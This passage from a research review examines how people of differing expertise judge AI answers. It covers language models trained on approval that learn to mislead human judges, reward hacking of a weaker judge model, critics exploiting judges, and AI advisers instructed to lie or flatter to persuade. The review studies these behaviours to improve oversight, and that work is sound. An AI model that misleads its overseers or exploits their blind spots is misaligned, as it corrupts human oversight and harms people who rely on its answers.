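Finding no mistake in an answer is only weak evidence that it is right if the search was unlikely to expose one. Suppose a person is 75% confident in an AI's answer, and that research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If the research finds no mistake, the person should become 81% confident. But across many such answers, their average confidence in the wrong ones should fall from 75% to 57%, because it drops to zero whenever the research exposes a mistake. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Recchia and colleagues attribute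 this to confirmation bias and suggest that people may have treated support for any part of the AI's answer as support for its conclusion.

Recchia and colleagues also asked participants about their experience of medicine, law and invented languages. None of these had a significant effect on how much probability people gave to the right answer (p ≥ 0.26). But this was a poor test of expertise, because they recorded each kind of experience only as present or absent and looked for its effect on all the questions together. Medical experience is unlikely to help with contract law, so a real benefit on the surgery questions could have gone unnoticed. They also say that the bias they found may not extend to expert judges, who would find the answers easier to evaluate.

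### Explanations people can follow but not verify

People can understand every sentence of an explanation and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. To study people in this position, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. The participants judged AI answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

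The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers split participants into five groups of 25 and showed the groups different explanations or none. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly: "I know the answer" | Judged correctly: "I might solve it" | Judged correctly: "I cannot solve it" |
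|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 62% | 64% | 57% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and the model's reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against the answer help people judge whether it is right. Their results only partly support this. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. People told right answers from wrong ones about as well with the full reasoning as with arguments for and against.

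Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the results don't establish which kind of explanation works best. The overall risk is clearer, because people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they were shown.

The last three columns come closest to comparing novices with experts. People who said they knew the answer judged the AI more accurately than people who could not solve the problem, whichever explanation they saw. The gap was largest when they saw only the answer (80% compared with 47%) and was about five percentage points when they saw the full reasoning or arguments for both sides. People who thought they could solve the problem with more time did only slightly better than those who could not solve it.

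However, the problems people recognised were probably easier, which may explain part of the gap. Those who claimed to know the answer also had to write it down before seeing the AI's, which may have helped them resist a wrong one. Some of the percentages for this group could rest on as few as 13 judgements, so they are too uncertain to show whether explanations weaken the advantage of knowing the answer.

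People's sense that an explanation had helped them was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

### Readers and programmers after training on approval

In the experiments so far, developers had not trained the AI to win approval on the specific task people were checking. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning to train two small language models, now long out of date, one to answer questions about stories and the other to write programs. The reward was an automatic stand-in for human approval. People then judged answers from before and after the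 training without knowing which were which.

Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the story answers. They had three minutes for each and could look at the story. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run them on their own test cases.

| Judges | Reward during training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Judges' error rate, before | Judges' error rate, after |
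|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Predicted ratings of story answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Readers | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programmers | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' answers but made the judges worse at evaluating them. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since readers used the full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

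The programmers accepted fewer wrong answers than the readers did, both before and after training. Their rate of accepting wrong answers also rose less, by 18 percentage points compared with about 24 for the readers, but both groups became about one and a half times as likely to accept a wrong answer. After training, the programmers accepted wrong programs slightly more often than the readers had accepted wrong answers before training.

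These figures are not a comparison of novices with experts. The two groups judged different tasks under different time limits, and only the programmers could run tests. They also judged answers from different models, trained with different rewards. Each group had some skill at its own task, and the programmers were students rather than professionals. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how results vary with the judges' ability.

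### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training made the result more likely. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. It also cut short about a third of the programming problems. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was true.

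Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two story versions, the one based on chatbot users' preferences. They used a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave the full story to both that model and the reward model. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had not improved. They did not repeat the tests with human judges. They agree that training on human approval can in general reward a model for misleading people.

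Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who stand by their claim. They say cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories. They withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The dispute is mainly about how often normal training would produce such a model. Wen and colleagues measured directly how often people accepted its wrong answers, and the critique gives no reason to doubt those measurements. The rerun suggests that a model with enough information may win approval more easily by being right. That is less reassuring for novice overseers, who are often in a similar position to the reward model that never saw the story.

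### When a model trains against its judge

A judge who resists wrong answers today may not resist them after a model has trained on that judge's approval, because the training discourages only the mistakes the judge notices.

Suppose wrong answers come in ten equally common kinds. A novice who recognises four kinds accepts 60% of wrong answers, while an expert who recognises eight accepts 20%. Training a model on either judge's approval gradually removes the kinds that judge recognises. Any wrong answers the model still gives will mostly be of the kinds that judge misses, so the judge, whether novice or expert, could accept nearly all of them.

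The expert is still the better judge to train against. Because the expert rejects eight kinds of wrong answer, the model has fewer ways to get a wrong answer accepted, and training pushes it more strongly towards the right one. But the expert's 20% acceptance rate before training is a poor estimate of the rate afterwards, so researchers would have to test the expert again on the trained model's answers.

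*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, reports this problem with an AI as the judge. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using the approval of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The smaller model, which stayed the same throughout training, could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the model in training soon overtook it.

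When the judge saw only the model's solutions, its approval kept rising while the model's accuracy reached a peak and then fell. The judge also got steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This decline began sooner when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge resembles a novice only loosely, because the change reduced its reasoning, not its knowledge of mathematics.

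In other runs, the researchers also trained the model as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but accuracy also stayed near the peak as training continued. This stability matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

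The critic could exploit the judge too. When its criticism had no length limit in early runs, the critic soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to set limits of up to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes.

The paper warns that a future AI could exploit the errors of human overseers in the same way. But it notes that this judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data, so people supervising a far more capable AI might fail in different ways. People can also change their standards during training, which this judge could not do, but they would only know a change was needed if they discovered that they had been approving wrong answers.

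## People arguing one to one with an AI persuader

When people check an AI's answers, the AI is usually defending a conclusion it reached itself, so researchers can't choose when it will be wrong. In the experiments below, researchers told the AI which side to argue and recorded what people thought before and after the conversation. If a question has a known answer, they can then count harmful and beneficial updates directly.

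### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Each question had two options, and many had counterintuitive answers. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). Participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

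Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to persuade the participant of an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, which gave the adviser a track record, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, both kinds of adviser argued against whatever the participant had answered.

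Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Adviser helpful until then | Adviser unhelpful until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure, right half the time | Yes | 95% | 61% |
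| 2 | Unsure, right half the time | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Even the helpful adviser argued for a wrong answer on this question, so every switch was a harmful update. Without feedback, the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48% of people and the one that had been right persuaded 38%, a difference that could easily be chance. When a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges of COVID-19 claims gave up right answers at a similar rate (51%).

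Feedback showed participants how often the adviser was right and who was right when they disagreed with it. Everyone had been right on two of the first four questions and wrong on the other two, and the adviser had disagreed with them on two of the four. By the fifth conversation, people with a helpful adviser must therefore have been wrong both times they disagreed with it, and people with an unhelpful adviser must have been right both times.

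Given that record, deferring to the helpful adviser was reasonable, yet in the third experiment it was a mistake every time. Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence about a speaker, but it is useful only if the speaker keeps behaving the same way. An AI that was honest wherever an overseer could check, and misled people only where nobody could check, would earn the same trust.

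In the third experiment, people who saw only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer switched 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. The arguments therefore accounted for much of the persuasion.

People could also distrust an adviser and still follow it. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them took its advice on the last question. They thought its errors were about as likely to be honest mistakes as the result of instructions to mislead them.

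The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students, and nobody earned anything for a right answer. People with more at stake might be more careful.

### When the truth had an advantage

Jones and colleagues also pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant and its past record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. People switched answers 81% of the time when the AI argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. The gap between these rates depended on how sure people were beforehand. The table gives rates from the researchers' statistical model.

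| Confidence in first answer | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

Unsure people were easy to persuade, and they followed the AI about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Confident people were more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one, perhaps because those who were right knew something that helped them find the flaw in a false argument.

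The advantage is too small to make such conversations safe. Suppose an adviser argues for the right answer half the time, and people always keep their answer when the adviser agrees with them. At the rates in the table, people who start 90% confident become more accurate only if fewer than 56% of their initial answers are right. In these experiments, 55% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right, so the conversations would have left those people about as accurate as before. An expert who started at 80% accuracy and changed answers at the same rates would fall to 64%.

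Some of the advantage of truth came from AI advisers conceding, which they did in 8% of conversations when they had the wrong answer and almost never when they had the right one. They conceded most often on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, but advisers who had to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations. Excluding the concessions reduced the overall advantage of truth to 8 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), though confidence still made a difference.

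Newer models may be less likely to help people by conceding. GPT-5, used in the fourth experiment, did not concede once in 702 conversations. The experiment also compared it with other participants acting as advisers. On the last question, these human advisers won people over 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one. For GPT-5, the rates were 78% and 63%, a smaller gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

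### Self-rated expertise and a liking for hard thinking

Confidence is a poor measure of expertise, so Jones and colleagues also asked participants how much they had studied physics, logic, probability, ethics and public policy. The scale ran from no study to a college major or professional experience. The researchers analysed only physics, logic and probability, which matched the questions.

People who rated their expertise higher were more confident and more accurate at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. Expertise had no significant effect on persuasion in physics (p = 0.65), in logic (p = 0.92) or in the three subjects combined (p = 0.40). In probability, people with more expertise were easier to persuade (p = 0.036), though one such result among several tests may well be due to chance.

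This is weak evidence about real experts. Only 3% of the expertise ratings were at the top of the scale, and the ratings were a poor guide to who knew the answers, since each extra unit went with only about two percentage points more accuracy. The researchers also chose the questions so that everyone started with the same share of right answers, which removed an expert's main advantage. The study therefore tests how firmly people held their answers, and it does not separate resistance to wrong arguments from resistance to right ones.

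People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, the AI's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait. Of the ten traits tested, only this one was still linked to persuasion after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and only for changes in confidence. The effect is small compared with that of feedback, which produced a 46-point gap between the two advisers in the third experiment. Need for cognition may also have made people slower to accept good arguments.

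The odds of persuading a participant were about two and a half times as high when the AI's opening message flattered them, even after accounting for how the participant had begun the conversation. Appeals to experts or institutions were associated with failure to persuade, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the other tactics. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so flattery may not have caused the difference.

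### Less sophisticated investors and a correct adviser

Less knowledgeable people were again easier to persuade in a study of financial misconceptions, and this time being persuaded benefited them. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, had people talk with a chatbot about the financial misconception they held most strongly. Such beliefs lead people to sell in a panic or avoid shares altogether. Participants rated their agreement with the misconception from −100 to 100 before and after the conversation.

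Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with a neutral statement, and the change was still there 10 days later. Most people moved towards having no opinion rather than rejecting the misconception. People with below-average self-rated financial sophistication moved about 23 points further than the rest, after adjusting for how strongly they had believed the misconception beforehand.

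Less sophisticated people found the chatbot more credible, which accounted for roughly a third of the difference between the groups. They would presumably have trusted it just as much if it had argued for a misconception, but no version of the experiment tested this, so it measured only beneficial updates.

The chatbot helped only when it was instructed to correct the misconception. In a second experiment, some people discussed their misconception with a chatbot that had no such instruction. Their average belief did not change significantly, but 27.6% of them believed the misconception more strongly afterward, compared with 10.8% of people who did an unrelated task. GPT-4o's answers about these statements were inconsistent and sometimes supported the misconception. A person with little knowledge can therefore become more convinced of a misconception after talking to an AI that nobody designed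 to mislead them.

The third experiment varied the complexity of the arguments. Arguments at the listener's level reduced agreement by 54 points on average. Arguments well below that level reduced agreement by about 26 points, and listeners found them less convincing and the AI less competent. Arguments well above the listener's level worked at least as well as those that matched it.

However, the groups probably differed in more than the arguments they received. The mismatched arguments had to be at least three levels away from the listener's own level. A beginner can't receive an argument three levels lower, so the people who got simple arguments must have been relatively sophisticated. Such people had changed their views less in the first experiment.

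McGuire's theory predicts that arguments novices can't follow will have little effect on them. There was no sign of that here, perhaps because the chatbot was clear even when its arguments were complex, or because complexity itself impressed people. If the result holds for false arguments, an AI could write every argument at a specialist's level without becoming less persuasive to novices.

### How openness can help or harm

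A little algebra shows why the same openness can have opposite results. Take questions with two possible answers. A judge starts out right with probability *a*, and the adviser argues for the right answer with probability *q*, whatever the judge thinks. Whenever they disagree, the judge switches with probability *s*. The judge then loses a right answer with probability *a*(1 − *q*)*s* and gains one with probability (1 − *a*)*qs*. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

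change in accuracy = *s*(*q* − *a*)

Openness, *s*, affects only the size of the change in the judge's accuracy. Accuracy rises if the adviser is right more often than the judge and falls if the adviser is right less often. In the invented example below, the novice starts at 50% accuracy and switches in 80% of disagreements, while the expert starts at 80% accuracy and switches in 40%.

| Adviser argues for the right answer | Novice ends at | Expert ends at |
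|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 86% | 86% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 68% |
| Never | 10% | 48% |

With a good adviser, the novice's openness fully makes up for their lack of knowledge. With an adviser that always misleads, the novice does far worse than the expert, although the expert also loses 32 points. The formula assumes that the judge can't tell good advice from bad, which is close to how the unsure participants behaved in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

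Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans to talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The AI was allowed to lie and argued either for the theory or against it. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage in the experiments. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it.

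Lacking a settled view did not make these participants impartial judges of what they heard. But arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguments for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments for it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

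### Expert persuaders and ordinary listeners

In the largest of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI models and people changed listeners' views on ten UK policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers. AI moved listeners 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. The listeners were ordinary online participants, so these results don't show whether experts are hard to persuade.

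The researchers measured how much listeners knew about the issue beforehand. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more (p < 0.001). These figures are differences between AI and human persuaders, so AI's total effect on each group could follow a different pattern. For example, the result would look the same if AI moved both groups equally and human persuaders moved the better-informed listeners 1.6 points further.

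Knowledge therefore narrowed the AI's lead a little but did not remove it. Policy views cannot be marked right or wrong, so nobody can say which of these changes were harmful. But the study did check the persuaders' factual claims, and listeners mostly could not tell accurate ones from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied (r = 0.05).

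AI's lead seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Similarly, in the experiment by Wood and colleagues, long messages persuaded students with little knowledge more than short ones did, though the long messages contained no extra information.

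When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an overseer may approve a wrong answer within minutes, and the approval stands even if the overseer later has doubts.

### Arguing back

An expert may know enough to object to a false argument, but still has to make the effort to do so. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who believed they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also found the AI more persuasive.

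The proposed explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. Two further results support it. When the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage also disappeared when people received a one-way message, because they couldn't argue with the author whether it was a human or an AI.

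The conversations recorded by Jones and colleagues fit this account. Participants openly disagreed in 29% of conversations with AI advisers and 39% of those with human advisers. The comparison is rough, because the AI figure includes earlier experiments with different participants. Nearly everyone the researchers asked had recognised the AI as an AI.

If experts behave the same way, some may know a good objection to a false argument and never raise it. They would then be less protected against an AI than their record of arguing with colleagues suggests. Novices would lose less protection because they have fewer objections to hold back. This is an inference, because Tomaino and Jung varied what people believed about their partner, not how much they knew about the subject.

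If Tomaino's explanation is right, arguing back protects wrong views as much as right ones, because people who argue come up with new reasons for what they already believe. In the financial study, people who wrote down their reasons for believing a misconception, with no chatbot involved, were about 9 percentage points more likely than people who did an unrelated task to end up believing it more strongly. Arguing back makes experts harder to persuade, but it helps them tell whether the AI is right only if their objections are better when it is wrong.

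The AI may also respond to objections with more persuasion. In a study reported by MIT Sloan, employees at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers with a false position conceded more often to people who disagreed with them at the start (11% of conversations) than to people who already agreed (2.6%), so challenging an AI may sometimes help. But an overseer learns little about whether an answer is right from an AI's firm, detailed defence of it.

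## Doctors with more and less experience given right and wrong AI advice

Medical experiments compare novices with experts more directly than most experiments do, because doctors at every stage of training read the same kinds of scan and researchers can show all of them the same wrong advice.

In most of these experiments, the advice is a label, a score or a highlighted area on an image, without a supporting argument, so they test automation bias more than persuasion. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when one should have rejected it based on one's own knowledge or the evidence. The less experienced participants are novices only compared with the other participants, since nearly all are doctors or medical students.

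### Mammograms with the wrong label

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms, which gave it a good track record, and then the wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

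| Radiologists | Number | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the categories wrong. They had over 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). There were only five people in that group, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

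The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more worrying than it was. Their average bias score for these cases was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced (p = 0.044) and 1.2 for the very experienced (p = 0.009).

Experience matters more when the AI is wrong more often. Very experienced radiologists lead inexperienced ones by 2.6 percentage points on mammograms the AI gets right and by 25.7 points on those it gets wrong. Their overall lead is therefore about 10 points at the test's 30% error rate, and would be about 4 points at a 5% error rate. The second estimate assumes that radiologists would treat a more reliable AI in the same way, though they would probably trust it more.

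At the 30% error rate, the inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time and the very experienced about 71%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would be right 70% of the time, so even the most experienced group would gain almost nothing by using its own judgement. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of the wrongly advised readings the radiologists would have got right without the suggestion.

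Wrong advice may mislead doctors partly by changing where they look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. Radiologists looked at those cases less, and the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Knowing what a tumour looks like doesn't help a specialist who doesn't examine the part of the image that contains it.

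### Chest X-rays and a label that changed nothing

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with advice, which was wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

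Right advice made radiologists about 40 percentage points more accurate than wrong advice did, and it made the other physicians about 38 points more accurate. The published figures imply that, when given wrong advice, radiologists were still right about 50% of the time, compared with 38% for the others. So the radiologists were better at the task, but the quality of the advice affected both groups about equally.

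Gaube and colleagues call doctors susceptible if they gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, as 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians did. But each doctor had only two cases with wrong advice. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of diagnosing each one correctly, 25% would get both wrong by chance. The figures are therefore weak evidence that some doctors are consistently easier to mislead.

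Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, while the other physicians did not. The supposed source had no significant effect on either group's accuracy. Radiologists also lowered their ratings for wrong advice much more than the other physicians did, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy just as much. A specialist's stated distrust of AI is therefore not good evidence that the specialist will resist its mistakes.

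### Eardrums before and after advice

Unlike those two experiments, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) recorded what participants thought before they saw the advice. The 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and classified each as normal or as showing one of two kinds of middle-ear disease. They then saw the same photographs with probability scores from an invented AI. The scores favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the photographs.

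The table shows accuracy before and after the advice. The last column in each half gives the net change as a share of the answers the advice could have improved or worsened.

| Clinical experience | Wrong advice: before, after | Right answers lost | Right advice: before, after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35%, 17% | 51% | 69%, 83% | 45% |
| Up to 5 years | 40%, 24% | 40% | 64%, 81% | 47% |
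| 6 to 10 years | 42%, 27% | 36% | 67%, 83% | 48% |
| 11 years or more | 56%, 36% | 36% | 71%, 87% | 55% |

When the advice was wrong, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, the largest drop of any group, but they still scored highest. They had started with more right answers and lost a smaller share of them than the students did. When the advice was right, they also corrected the largest share of their errors. These results suggest that they were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than generally reluctant to change their minds.

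The evidence is limited because only three photographs came with wrong advice and the most experienced group had only 34 doctors. Those three photographs were also harder than the rest, and some answers might have changed on a second look without any advice. Across all participants, 54% of initially right answers (174 of 322) became wrong after the AI contradicted them.

### Residents reading written reports

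Experience protected doctors much more in a study of 20 radiology residents at different stages of training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 Turbo to help write 15 fictional breast cases, each describing the patient and the findings in words. Residents also saw an AI estimate of cancer risk with a short interpretation, and recommended what to do next.

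When the estimate was wrong, the ten junior residents' accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The accuracy of the ten senior residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, fell from 90.7% to 89.3%. In cases of cancer, a misleading estimate reduced the juniors' accuracy from 92% to 48%. The seniors' average confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the juniors.

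A difference in the tasks may explain why senior trainees resisted wrong advice almost completely while Dratsch's specialists did not. The residents read reports in which someone had already described the lump or shadow, so a resident who knew the rules could apply them to the description and see that the AI's estimate didn't fit. Radiologists looking at a real mammogram have to decide what is there before they can apply any rule. The wrong estimates given to the residents also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, which is a large error.

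This explanation fits an observation in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Expertise probably protects doctors most when it lets them quickly test the advice.

### What larger studies found

Several of these experiments are too small to be included in the stricter evidence reviews. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 decision-makers. That minimum would exclude Dratsch's study of 27 radiologists and the study of 20 residents.

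Eleven of the studies examined whether expertise affected how clinicians responded to AI advice. In four, experts agreed with the AI less often than novices. The other seven found no clear relationship. Agreeing less often isn't necessarily an advantage, since the AI may be right. Only two studies in the review reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

Seventeen studies, including some of those eleven, compared how much AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts. The two groups gained about equally in nine studies, non-experts gained more in six, and experts gained more in two. Some studies defined experts by years of experience and others by level of training, so a real effect in one kind of expert could fail to show up in these totals.

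Good advice can also narrow the gap between more and less experienced doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, blood specialists scored higher than other doctors on five cases before everyone saw a language model's suggested diagnoses. Afterward, scores no longer differed significantly across the four experience levels. With seven doctors at each level, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

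### Rejecting advice that was right

Experts can also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 doctors who looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. The AI marked suspicious areas on the video. The table compares the doctors' diagnoses with and without the AI.

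| Outcome | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 68% (509 of 752) | 71% (201 of 282) |
| Corrected a wrong answer when AI was right | 38% (70 of 183) | 28% (16 of 57) |
| Gave up a right answer when AI was wrong | 29% (15 of 52) | 28% (5 of 18) |
| Gave up a right answer when AI was also right | 1.3% (6 of 457) | 2.7% (5 of 183) |
| Right with AI | 75% (562 of 752) | 74% (208 of 282) |

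Experts started slightly ahead of non-experts but gained less from the AI, so the two groups finished level. The AI was right in 85% of these decisions, so both groups would have done better by accepting all its suggestions.

Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one despite correct AI advice (p = 0.042). They suggest this is because experienced doctors distrust algorithms. But the result is based on five changes by experts and six by non-experts, and distrust doesn't easily explain why doctors would abandon an answer the AI agreed with. Doctors who watch a difficult video twice may change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI.

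When the AI was right, both groups still got 19% of diagnoses wrong. The experts accepted corrections less often, which is a more plausible sign of distrust, though that difference could also be due to chance. It is also unclear how many experts took part, because the paper lists four but reports a number of expert decisions that would fit six.

Doctors may also fail to benefit from a language model that performs better than they do. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians could have scored much higher by deferring to it more.

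The best-known evidence that expertise can lead people to undervalue an algorithm comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and that this hurt their accuracy. Researchers often measure such reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

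A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. Suppose the right answer is 40, a layperson and a professional both first estimate 60, and the algorithm's estimate is 35. If the layperson gives the advice a weight of 0.5, their final estimate is 47.5. If the professional gives it a weight of 0.2, theirs is 55, which is twice as far from the right answer.

### Why resistance can grow without discernment

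In the Barrett's study, experts kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI, and non-experts did so in 64%. Nearly all of this difference came from cases where the AI was right. Experts changed their answer in 28% of disagreements whether the AI was right or wrong, so their resistance did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Differences in confidence could produce this pattern. Suppose doctors change their answer whenever they are less than 70% sure of it. A novice might be less sure than that on 60% of cases and an expert on 20%. If the expert is just as sure of wrong answers as of right ones, the expert will reject good and bad advice equally often. To be more discerning, the expert would have to be less sure when wrong than when right. The experts in the Barrett's study were more confident than the non-experts regardless of how well they performed.

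Experts may also overestimate how often they are right when an AI disagrees with them. For a yes-or-no question, let *a* be the doctor's accuracy and *p* the AI's. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is:

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*)]

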